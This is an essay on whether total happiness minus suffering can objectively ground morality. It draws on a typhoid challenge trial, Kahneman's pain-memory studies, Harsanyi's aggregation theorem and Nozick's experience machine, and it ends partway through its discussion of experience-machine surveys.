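# Can an Objective Measure of Good and Bad Ground Morality? Welfare, Moral Disagreement and Majority Preference

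## What does it mean to say that good and bad can be measured objectively?

Some moral philosophers hold that a single quantity determines what is good and bad, and that its size is a matter of fact, like an object's mass or temperature. The usual candidate is the total happiness minus the total suffering of all beings that can feel either. This is the main example of a *welfare measure*, a rule that gives each state of the world one number for how well the beings in it fare. These philosophers say that an outcome with a higher number is better, and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

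The idea took its modern form in Britain, where Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1789 that legislators add up the pleasures and pains an act would cause, weighing each by factors such as intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill defended the doctrine in *Utilitarianism* (1861), though he thought some pleasures were better in kind than others. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) is the most careful nineteenth-century statement of it.

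### A trial that hurts some people and helps others

Disputes over medical research show what an objective measure of good and bad would be for. *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine* (Jin, Gibani and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Oxford in 2015 and 2016 in which 112 healthy adults received a new typhoid vaccine, an older one, or a meningitis vaccine for comparison. About a month later, nearly all of them swallowed live typhoid bacteria. The doctors withheld fever-reducing drugs until a volunteer met the criteria for a diagnosis, then treated the infection with antibiotics. Of the 103 people analysed, 50 met the trial's definition of typhoid, and 23 of them reported severe symptoms. The new vaccine cut the infection rate by 54.6%.

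The volunteers had nothing medical to gain from catching typhoid, but other people stood to gain a great deal. Jin and colleagues put the toll of the disease at about 20 million infections and 200,000 deaths a year. According to *Controlled human infectious models, a path forward*, the trial supplied key data for the World Health Organization's advisers, who recommended the new type of vaccine for children in regions where typhoid is endemic. The Coalition against Typhoid's *Typhoid vaccines* reports that introduction campaigns have vaccinated nearly 150 million children so far.

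Someone with a welfare measure has a procedure for deciding whether it was right to run the trial. They subtract the suffering from the happiness in the world with the trial, do the same for the world without it, and compare the two results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 50 infections causes a volunteer 10 units of suffering and that one case of typhoid causes a child 30. The volunteers' suffering comes to 500 units, so the trial prevents more suffering than it causes if it prevents at least 17 childhood cases.

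Those 500 units should be weighed against what the trial added to what would have happened anyway, not against all 150 million children. Later field studies in Bangladesh, Malawi and Nepal found that the vaccine prevented 79 to 85% of cases, and governments would presumably have adopted it eventually on that evidence. The trial's benefit is therefore only the cases it prevented by getting the vaccine adopted sooner. With 20 million infections a year, even a small gain in time would probably outweigh those 500 units. The approach is attractive because it turns a moral dispute into a problem of measurement, so people can improve a rough estimate like this one by collecting more data.

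Many people who think about such trials reject the procedure. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, by Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, describes a dispute between those who want a hard cap on the risk to volunteers, however large the benefit, and those who would accept any risk that the benefits justify. David Resnik supports a cap and would allow no more than a 1% chance of serious harm such as death or permanent disability. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and revised since, contains the rule that the purposes of research can "never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". By contrast, Chappell and Singer argue in *Pandemic ethics* that if a society may expose health workers to a certain risk to reduce the overall harm from a virus, it may expose fully informed volunteers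 to a comparable risk for promising research.

An intermediate proposal by Williams and colleagues, reported by Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, would require the expected benefit to the public to at least equal the expected harm to participants in a low-risk study. The benefit would have to be 100 times the harm in a medium-risk study, and 100,000 times the harm where participants run a 10% risk of dying. Someone who judged studies by total happiness minus total suffering would require slightly more benefit than harm in every case, since the expected harm already takes the probability of death into account. Supporters of the two approaches could therefore agree on every medical fact, including how much each fever hurts, and still disagree about whether to run the study.

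### Four claims in one

A defender of the Oxford trial might say that it was right because it reduced suffering overall, and that this is an objective fact. That statement contains four claims.

- *Quantity*: there is a fact about how much happiness and suffering an outcome contains.
- *Value*: that quantity is all that makes an outcome good or bad.
- *Rightness*: the right act is the one that makes the quantity as large as possible.
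- *Independence*: all this is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it.

Quantity is a claim about experience, and someone with no moral views could accept it. Value adds hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. Rightness is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, measured as happiness minus suffering. A person can accept Value without accepting Rightness. She may agree that the trial made the world better and still think that doctors must not make healthy people ill to achieve this.

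"Objective" has several meanings, and the one relevant to Independence is *stance-independent*. A claim is stance-independent if it is true whatever anyone believes or feels about the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. If everyone on earth came to believe that it was not carbon, everyone would be wrong, but if everyone came to think it worth $2,000, it would be worth $2,000. People who accept Independence think that the wrongness of an act is like the diamond's composition rather than its price, so a whole society, or all of humanity, could approve of something and be mistaken. Since everyone might be wrong about such facts, showing that morality is objective would not show that anybody can find out what it requires.

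### Private experience and public fact

The fact that happiness and suffering are subjective does not by itself rule out an objective measure based on them, because "subjective" has two meanings. *How to study consciousness scientifically* (Searle, 1998) distinguishes them. The first concerns how people can settle a claim. The claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is objective in this sense, while the claim that he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion. The second concerns how a thing exists. A pain exists only as somebody's experience, while a mountain exists whether or not anyone experiences it. Something can be subjective in the second sense and still be a matter of fact. Searle's own example is the pain in his lower back, which exists only because he feels it, though anyone who denies that he has it is wrong.

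The same holds for the Oxford volunteers. The researchers could measure a fever with a thermometer, but they had to learn from the volunteers how bad a headache was. If a nurse had suspected a volunteer of exaggerating a headache that was in fact severe, the nurse would have been mistaken about something real, even though only the volunteer could feel it.

A harder case is the view, held by some philosophers, that a sensation counts as suffering only if the person who has it minds it. Suffering then depends on the sufferer's attitude, whereas stance-independence concerns the attitudes of whoever is judging the claim. Similarly, who won an election depends entirely on how people chose to vote, but a historian who names the wrong winner has still made an error. It is therefore safer to speak of independence from stances than of independence from minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy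 points out that the moral status of an act nearly always depends on something mental, such as the agent's intention or the pain that follows. If any dependence on minds ruled out objectivity, almost no claim about an act's moral status could be objective. The election example also suggests why it is hard to classify the view that whatever most people prefer is good, since a majority's preference is both a plain fact and a fact about attitudes.

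Searle's distinction helps the welfare view by removing one objection to Quantity, but it leaves open whether pains come in amounts that anyone can add up across people. It gives no support to Value, because getting from "this suffering is real" to "this suffering is really bad" requires a moral premise, and the dispute about objectivity is over the status of that premise.

### Five views of one sentence

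Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main positions are easiest to tell apart by how their defenders treat a sentence that almost everyone would be willing to say.

| Position | How its defenders treat "torture is wrong" |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | It is true, and would remain true if everyone approved of torture. |
| Subjectivism | The attitudes of those who judge, whether one person or a group, make it true. In the simplest version, I speak truly if I disapprove of torture. |
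| Relativism | It is true by the standards of some people or societies and may be false by the standards of others. |
| Non-cognitivism | It is neither true nor false. The speaker is expressing an attitude or giving a command. |
| Error theory | It is not true. The speaker is trying to state an objective moral fact, and there are none. |

The differences are clearer when people disagree. In *Is Ethics Objective?*, Sider imagines one group that says torturing people is wrong and another that says it is right. An objectivist thinks one group is mistaken. A simple subjectivist thinks both are correct, because each accurately reports its own approval or disapproval. An emotivist, an early kind of non-cognitivist, thinks neither is correct, because the groups are in effect saying "Boo!" and "Yay!". A. J. Ayer, the best-known emotivist, thought that "Stealing money is wrong" does no more than "Stealing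 money!!" said in a tone of disapproval.

Error theory holds that moral claims are meant as assertions but that nothing in the world makes them true. An atheist takes roughly the same view of "God loves you". J. L. Mackie defended error theory in 1977, arguing, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (2011) puts it, that objective moral properties would be metaphysically "queer" and that it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. An error theorist may loathe torture, and rejects "torture is morally permissible" along with "torture is wrong", so the theory does not approve of wickedness, though people easily mistake it for doing so.

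Relativism is also easy to misunderstand. A utilitarian might think it is right to infect volunteers when a cure exists and wrong when none does. She is not a relativist, because she applies one standard to both situations. A relativist can believe that moral facts are stance-independent. For example, someone might believe that people of different castes have different duties, whatever anyone thinks about it.

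Realism fits the way people talk. "Stealing is wrong" can follow an "if", become a question or serve as a premise, like an ordinary description and unlike a cry of "Boo!" Realists have more trouble explaining what sort of fact could place a demand on everyone, which makes a welfare measure attractive to them. According to Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, one way a realist can answer the charge that moral properties are mysterious is to say that being valuable is the same as being pleasant. If so, value has the same causes and effects as pleasure, and people can learn about it in the same way. This is a form of naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties, open to observation or science. Non-naturalists deny it. The most influential of them, G. E. Moore, argued in 1903 that one can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

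Someone who holds one of these positions can accept some of the four claims and reject others. An error theorist can fully accept Quantity, since the volunteers' headaches were as real as any others. A subjectivist who cares only about happiness can accept Value, and add that happiness is good because she cares about it and that honour would have been good had she cared about honour. As for Rightness, Peter Singer argued for utilitarian conclusions for decades while following R. M. Hare, who took moral judgments to be prescriptions and not reports of fact. Singer later came to believe in objective moral truths and remained a utilitarian. Moore, conversely, was a realist who thought hedonism false and counted the enjoyment of beauty and the affection between friends among the greatest goods. A realist who believes that volunteers have rights which no total of welfare can override is even further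 from the welfare view, and just as committed to objectivity.

Even if realism were refuted, people could therefore still maximise happiness as a policy they care about. Proving realism would not show that morality is about happiness, because the moral truths might concern promises, rights or beauty. Anyone defending the whole view has to argue for each of the four claims separately.

The oldest argument against Independence starts from the fact that people disagree. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second or third century CE (Harland, *Mediterranean peoples*, 2022), observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the passage and warns against reading modern distinctions into ancient authors, though moral realism seems to be the target.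 Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated in 1925), preserves a version that bears directly on the welfare view. The sceptics argued that whatever is good by nature must be good for everyone, just as snow is cold to everyone, but that Epicurus thought pleasure good and Antisthenes thought it bad.

The argument from disagreement is weak on its own, since a diamond is still carbon when somebody denies it. Modern critics of moral objectivity have therefore added to it. Some argue that the absence of moral facts best explains why moral disagreements persist, others that the parties mean different things by "good", and others that nobody can claim to know what is good while so many capable people disagree.

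## Can happiness and suffering be added up on a single scale?

The first of the four claims, Quantity, is that happiness and suffering can be added up into a single total. Total happiness minus total suffering can determine what is good only if this is true. Quantity implies that every headache, grief and pleasant afternoon has a size, and that these sizes can be summed across different people. This is a much stronger claim than that some headaches are worse than others.

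### The formula and an example

Suppose that at each moment t a being i feels happiness of intensity hᵢ(t) and suffering of intensity sᵢ(t). The welfare measure for a period is then:

W = Σᵢ ∫ (hᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t)) dt

The integral adds up one being's happiness minus suffering over time, so two hours of steady pain count twice as much as one hour. The Σ adds these totals across all beings.

Calculating W requires a *zero point*, the level at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Without one, we could not tell whether another hour of an experience would raise or lower the total. It requires a *unit*, so that we can say one pain is twice as intense as another and not merely worse. It also requires a *rate of exchange* between happiness and suffering, which the formula sets at one to one, and some reason to think that one person's unit is the same size as another's.

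Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect three people. Under policy A, the first person has happiness of 8 and suffering of 2, the second has happiness of 6 and suffering of 1, and the third has happiness of 0 and suffering of 7. Under policy B, each person has happiness of 3 and suffering of 2.

| How the units count | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
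| All equally | 14 − 10 = 4 | 9 − 6 = 3 | A |
| Suffering counts 1.5 times | 14 − 15 = −1 | 9 − 9 = 0 | B |
| The third person's units count double | 6 + 5 − 14 = −3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | B |

A small change in weighting would put B ahead of A. This happens if suffering counts for more than 1.25 times as much as happiness, or if the third person's units count for more than 1.125 times as much as the others'.

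Each of these adjustments could be either a factual correction or a moral judgment. Someone who multiplies suffering by 1.5 because she thinks people under-report it is making a claim about experience, that a reported suffering of 2 is as intense as a happiness of 3. Someone else might accept the reported intensities but make the moral claim that relieving suffering is more important than adding happiness. Better measurement could not refute that claim. Likewise, the third person may be a stoic who says 7 where others would say 14, or she may be the king's daughter, whose feelings the government thinks are more important than other people's.

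The zero point doesn't affect this comparison, because lowering everyone's score by one unit would reduce both totals by three and leave A ahead. It does matter when the options differ in how long an experience lasts or how many people exist, because the position of zero then determines whether each extra hour or person adds to the total or subtracts from it.

### Measuring experience from moment to moment

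In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continuously record a person's level of pleasure as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line, which the integral in the formula calculates.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) tried to turn this fantasy into a method. They call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a moment its "instant utility". Researchers can measure it by having people move a knob or answer a prompt during the experience. The three respond to the objection that feelings are private by saying that loudness is private too. Psychologists have still found orderly relations between a stimulus's physical strength and how strong people say it feels, and these relations are similar across people. The same is true of the pleasure of drinking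 sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks.

Kahneman and colleagues also think that people can recognise the zero point. Someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The researchers regard "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" as an equally distinctive state.

They make three further assumptions to get from moments to a total. First, adding a neutral period to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Second, raising the level of any moment never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when the total is an integral over time, as Edgeworth thought.

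However, the raw ratings have to be rescaled before they go into the integral. A patient who rates her pain at 8 and later at 4 has said that the first moment was worse, but not that it was twice as bad. If she judges that one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, then the 8 should count three times as much as the 4. Comparisons like this can give one person's experiences a unit, but that unit comes from her judgment, not from an instrument.

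The assumption about replacing parts can also be disputed. It implies that order is irrelevant, so a week that goes from misery to delight has the same total as the same week in reverse. Any effect of the earlier days on the later ones counts only if it changes how the later ones feel. Kahneman and colleagues accept this and restrict the theory to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience the relevant standard.

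### Remembered pain

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and collaborators suggest that people's later reports of how much they suffered are badly wrong as measures of the total, even though such reports would be much easier to collect.

In an experiment published in 1993, 32 people twice held a hand in painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial added 30 seconds, during which the experimenter let the water warm to 15°C without telling them. Nobody described the extra half-minute as pleasant, so the long trial contained more pain. But 22 of the 32 chose the long trial when they had to pick one to repeat. For 21 people, the pain had eased noticeably by the end, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14, and 17 of them chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment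 with 37 new people, 65% preferred the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a "peak-end" rule: people judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last moments, and almost ignore how long it lasted. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but the correlation between length and remembered pain was only 0.03, compared with 0.67 between the peak-end average and remembered pain. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on such judgments and found that the peak-end effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effect of duration.

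*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the ordinary group, and afterwards rated the whole procedure at 4.4, against 4.9. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 97 pain-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the other, so the two groups went through much the same total pain but remembered it differently.

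The doctors hoped that better memories would bring patients back for later screening. Over about five years, 53% of the extended group returned, against 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 96%. If that is right, the extra discomfort might even raise total welfare by preventing some cancers.

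These results support Quantity in one respect. People who choose the longer trial are making a mistake, presumably about how much pain they felt. When the researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost never chose the option with more pain. But the gap between experience and memory also raises the question of which one a measure of happiness should track. In a 2018 interview with Amir Mandel, Kahneman said he had come to think it more important for people to be satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. His view casts doubt on Value more than on Quantity, because each moment had a certain intensity regardless of how people remember it.

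### Comparing one person with another

Someone with a spare concert ticket may give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses this case to show that people constantly compare other people's feelings. He also points out that utilitarians need to know only whether Ann would gain more from the concert than Bob would, not which of them is happier to begin with.

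Many economists have followed Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1932 that even such limited comparisons have no scientific meaning. Harsanyi replies that the same psychological laws presumably govern everyone. If two people differ in what they enjoy, some difference in their genes, education or experience explains it, and someone who knew the laws and the differences could work out how much each would enjoy the concert. Nobody knows these laws well, so people make mistakes, especially about those from other cultures, but their judgments can be mistaken without being meaningless. Harsanyi admits that he doesn't know how to judge some cases, such as people who claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy.

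The colonoscopy studies provide some evidence on whether people share a common scale. An observer watched 53 of the Toronto patients and estimated their pain every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings of the procedure, and the doctors' overall ratings correlated with the patients' at 0.67. Kahneman and colleagues take such results as a sign that people do share a scale.

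High correlations don't rule out a systematic error, though. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy*, based on patients in Amsterdam in 2023 and 2024, reports such an error. A deeper problem is that observers judge pain by winces and groans. A patient who felt everything twice as strongly as others, but had learned to wince and use numbers as they do, would produce exactly the same data. The best reason to think such patients are rare is that human nervous systems are much alike. This is a good reason, but it supports only rough comparisons.

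One way to measure happiness exactly is to use the smallest increase a person can notice as the unit. Edgeworth proposed this, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends a version of it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, object that the method works only if every noticeable step is the same amount of well-being for everyone. If Ann can distinguish 100 steps between neutral and bliss and Bob only 50, Ann's bliss counts for twice as much as Bob's. Ann might feel more than Bob, or she might just notice smaller differences.

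Measuring hormones or the firing of neurons has a similar weakness, because it relies on the assumption that the same physical change always makes the same difference to well-being. Health economists sometimes ask how many people with a mild condition one would have to help to do as much good as curing one person with a severe condition. The numerical answers cannot be evidence that benefits to different people add up, because the question presupposes that they do.

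### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

The rate of exchange between happiness and suffering is the hardest of the four requirements to treat as a matter of fact. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and displeasure to warmth and cold, and describe them as two separate scales that meet at the neutral point. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) adds that separate brain systems seem to produce good and bad feelings and can be active at the same time, though he still finds it useful to give each moment a single value. If there are two scales, their units need not match. For example, it is unclear what would make it true that a bath feels exactly as hot as a snowball feels cold.

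People's judgments of mixed experiences might supply a rate for weighing pleasure against pain. If an episode with an hour of pain and ten minutes of pleasure is good overall, the pleasure must be, on average, more than six times as intense as the pain. But someone must first judge that the episode is good overall. A person who has felt both the pain and the pleasure can at least compare them, but nobody has felt both when the pain is one person's and the pleasure another's, as in policy A.

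Some philosophers deny that there is any rate of exchange between happiness and suffering. Karl Popper, in a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, held that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness", because suffering is an appeal for help and there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He thought pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain another's. Someone who agrees would ignore the happiness and choose policy B, which contains 6 units of suffering to policy A's 10. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* reports a similar remark by Stevan Harnad, that "my orgasms cannot be traded off against others' agony".

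Popper's claim is about what people owe to each other, and he could accept any measurement of the intensities. Defenders of the one-to one rate are also making a moral claim when they hold, against Popper, that equal intensities cancel out. No experiment on pleasure and pain could show which view is right. Subtracting suffering from happiness, as the formula does, therefore already assumes part of Value.

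### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if all the measurements were available, someone might combine them in a way other than adding them, for instance by looking only at the worst-off person. Hilary Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham and Mill said very little to justify adding. John Harsanyi (1955) offered a proof to justify it in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*.

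His aggregation theorem is about prospects, which are gambles with known chances of various outcomes. It has three premises, which later authors often state in terms of what is good for people and not, as he did, what they prefer:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
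3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

A ranking obeys the axioms if we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the better of two prospects always has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. For example, suppose a banana is the best outcome for Ann, with utility 1, and a coconut is the worst, with utility 0. A strawberry then has utility 0.7 if it is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut.

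The core of the proof compares two ways of using a coin to hand out treats to Ann and Bob. In the first, both get a treat on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, Ann gets a treat on heads and Bob gets one on tails. Either way, each has a 50% chance of a treat, so by the third premise the two prospects are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of each prospect is the average value of its two outcomes. If the outcome in which neither gets a treat has value zero, then the value of both getting one equals the value of only Ann getting one plus the value of only Bob getting one. Harsanyi extended this reasoning and concluded that overall goodness must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

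Someone who thinks equality is good in itself will reject the third premise, because they will prefer the coin toss that treats Ann and Bob alike however it lands. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to overall goodness. If there is only one treat, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann, even if her having it is exactly as good an outcome as Bob's having it. But the second premise implies that the toss is no better, because an average of two equal values cannot exceed either of them.

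The theorem also leaves open much of what a welfare measure must specify. Harsanyi's premises don't refer to happiness, so a person can accept them whatever she thinks makes a life go well. They also allow unequal weights, such as counting the third person's units double in the example above. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that it makes no difference who is at which level of well-being, which makes sense only if different people's levels can be compared.

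### Sen's objection

The best-known criticism comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who saw no reason to assume that Harsanyi's utilities are proportional to well-being. The utilities represent how good various gambles are for a person. Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If Ann and Bob each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Bob has none, the sum is about 3.2. Adding utilities then favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. Someone who ranks outcomes this way gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Such a *prioritarian* can accept every step of the theorem.

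Harsanyi could close the gap with an assumption, named after Daniel Bernoulli, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected well-being is higher. But then a gamble with equal chances of doubling all one's well-being and losing it all would be exactly as good as keeping what one has, which few people would accept. Harsanyi did not see the difficulty, and he accused Sen of accepting the utilitarian formula while hiding it behind a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

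Greaves thinks that Harsanyi was closer to the truth than his critics allow. In her view, earlier utilitarians never gave "well-being" a definite scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one on which well-being and utility agree. Similarly, calling one box twice as large as another can be unclear until we decide whether to compare their heights or their volumes. Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi by arguing instead that the utility behind choices and the utility people feel are the same. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but does not think it rescues Harsanyi's argument. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) respond to Sen by strengthening the theorem's assumptions so that its conclusion has a utilitarian reading.

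Greaves's reply is less useful to a hedonist than to other utilitarians. Bentham thought that pleasures had intensities regardless of how anyone ranked gambles, and the hospital studies were attempts to record those intensities. If felt intensities have definite sizes, Sen is right that whether utilities match them is a further question. If felt intensities have no definite sizes, Harsanyi's method can still supply a scale, but those who adopt it are choosing a way to assign numbers, not discovering how much happiness there is.

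### Adding gains or multiplying them

Philosophers usually defend rules for combining people's interests by appeal to their own intuitions about a few cases. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares two such rules with the judgments of a larger number of people. Adults in the United States saw three proposals for a local health service, each with different benefits for three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The *utilitarian sum* adds the groups' gains, and the *Nash product*, which derives from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies them.

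In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first proposal's savings have the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second's have the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. Other scenarios involved days of waiting, minutes of travel and extra years of life.

When the rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal favoured by the Nash product in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the one favoured by the sum in 37 (17%). With charts, the counts were 145 to 165 of 216 for the product, depending on the chart, and 24 to 38 for the sum. The results without charts are less reliable, because even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

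This is good evidence that people dislike lopsided distributions of money and time, but weak evidence against adding up welfare. Participants compared dollars, minutes, days and years rather than welfare itself. Many people would think the first $50 off a bill helps a patient more than the next $50, and someone who thinks so can prefer the even split because it produces more total welfare. Moore and colleagues note that choosing the highest product is mathematically the same as choosing the highest sum of logarithms. The question also asked for a compromise, which may have led people to look for an option every group could accept.

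If the Nash product replaced the welfare measure, nobody would need to know whether Ann's unit is as large as Bob's, because doubling all of one person's units doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the choice of zero point would become crucial. The researchers used only gains of at least one because the rule works badly below that. It fails when people suffer on balance, since two people at −7 multiply to +49, the same score as two people at +7.

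### Hard to measure, or nothing to measure?

Something can exist even if it is hard to measure. A definite number of people in Oxford had a headache on 1 January 1800, although nobody will ever find out how many. The conclusion that unmeasurable amounts of happiness do not exist requires something like operationalism, the view that a concept has definite content only if there is a procedure for measuring it. Greaves rejects this view as too strict, but she also rejects the opposite view, that a concept has definite content whenever people feel they grasp it.

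Her boxes are a different kind of case. Someone who knows every length, area and volume and still asks whether one box is "really" twice as large is not missing any fact. Total welfare would be like this if people who knew exactly what everyone felt still could not settle the sum. If Harsanyi is right that the same laws govern everyone's feelings, such knowledge would probably settle a good deal about comparisons between people. It would probably not settle how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Two observers could know exactly what the third person's suffering under policy A and the first person's happiness were like, and still disagree about whether one made up for the other.

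Many comparisons do not depend on these choices. Sen suggested in 1970 that comparisons between people might be partial, so that one outcome counts as better when it ranks higher under every acceptable way of setting the units. The Oxford typhoid trial would pass a demanding version of this test. There is suffering on both sides, so the comparison doesn't require a rate of exchange between suffering and happiness. If the volunteers' suffering counted ten times as heavily as the children's, the 500 invented units would become 5,000, and the trial would have to prevent 167 childhood cases instead of 17, still a tiny share of one year's infections. The comparison between policies A and B fails the test, because modest changes in the weights reverse their order. There can therefore be facts about which of two outcomes contains more welfare even if there is no single correct number for each of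 them.

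## Is happiness minus suffering the only thing that matters?

An exact calculation of total happiness minus total suffering might still leave out part of what is good. Value, the second of the four claims, is that this number is all that makes an outcome good or bad. Value is false if a life can go well or badly for reasons other than how it feels to the person living it, or if something can make the world better without making anyone's life better.

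### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers mostly choose between three accounts of *well-being*, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and displeasure count. Desire theorists think people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists usually include pleasure, but they think other things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are also good, even for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

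Someone could build a welfare measure on any of these accounts. A desire theorist would add up satisfied desires but also need something to subtract. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, gives the example of people who hate cats. On one proposal, not having a cat is good for them, while on a more recent one, having a cat is bad for them. The more recent proposal gives desire theorists a counterpart to suffering.

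The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that helps to separate the three accounts. One businessman has a family who love him and colleagues who respect him. Another believes the same about himself, but his family and colleagues are pretending for their own gain. In Kagan's version, the two lives feel exactly alike. Suppose instead that the deceived man's life is slightly more pleasant, because people who are pretending never argue with him. Hedonists and list theorists would then disagree about which life is better, and desire theorists would need to know what the man wants.

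| Account | Better life if he wants to be loved | Better life if he wants only to feel loved |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Deceived | Deceived |
| Desire satisfaction | Honest | Deceived |
| Objective list | Honest | Honest |

Hedonism is the least popular of the three theories of well-being among philosophers. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 53% of the 967 who answered a question about well-being accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism.

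### The experience machine

Many philosophers rejected hedonism because of a single thought experiment. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains. They would float in a tank, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could use the machines too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life.

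Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

His argument against hedonism, spelled out, goes like this:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life with less pleasure.
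2. Almost everyone would refuse to enter, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them.
5. So hedonism is false.

The fourth step infers what is good from what people care about, but that is not a proof. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. Nozick thought that a connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why people desire it, so his case didn't rest on desire. A subjectivist could accept the first three steps, refuse to enter the machine, and say that reality matters only because people care about it.

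Nozick also argued that the total would be the wrong measure even if happiness were the only thing people cared about. Suppose two lives contain the same total happiness, but one grows steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the first, and Nozick thought they would give up some happiness to have it. If they are right, Kahneman and colleagues' assumption that the order of experiences makes no difference is false as a claim about what makes a life good. A hedonist can reply that people who picture an improving life also picture the pleasure of looking forward, which the total already includes. But that reply works only if the preference disappears once people are sure the totals are equal.

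### What people choose when the case changes

For decades philosophers relied on the second premise without testing it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 preferred reality. This is weaker support for Nozick than it looks, because about a third of those who preferred reality gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

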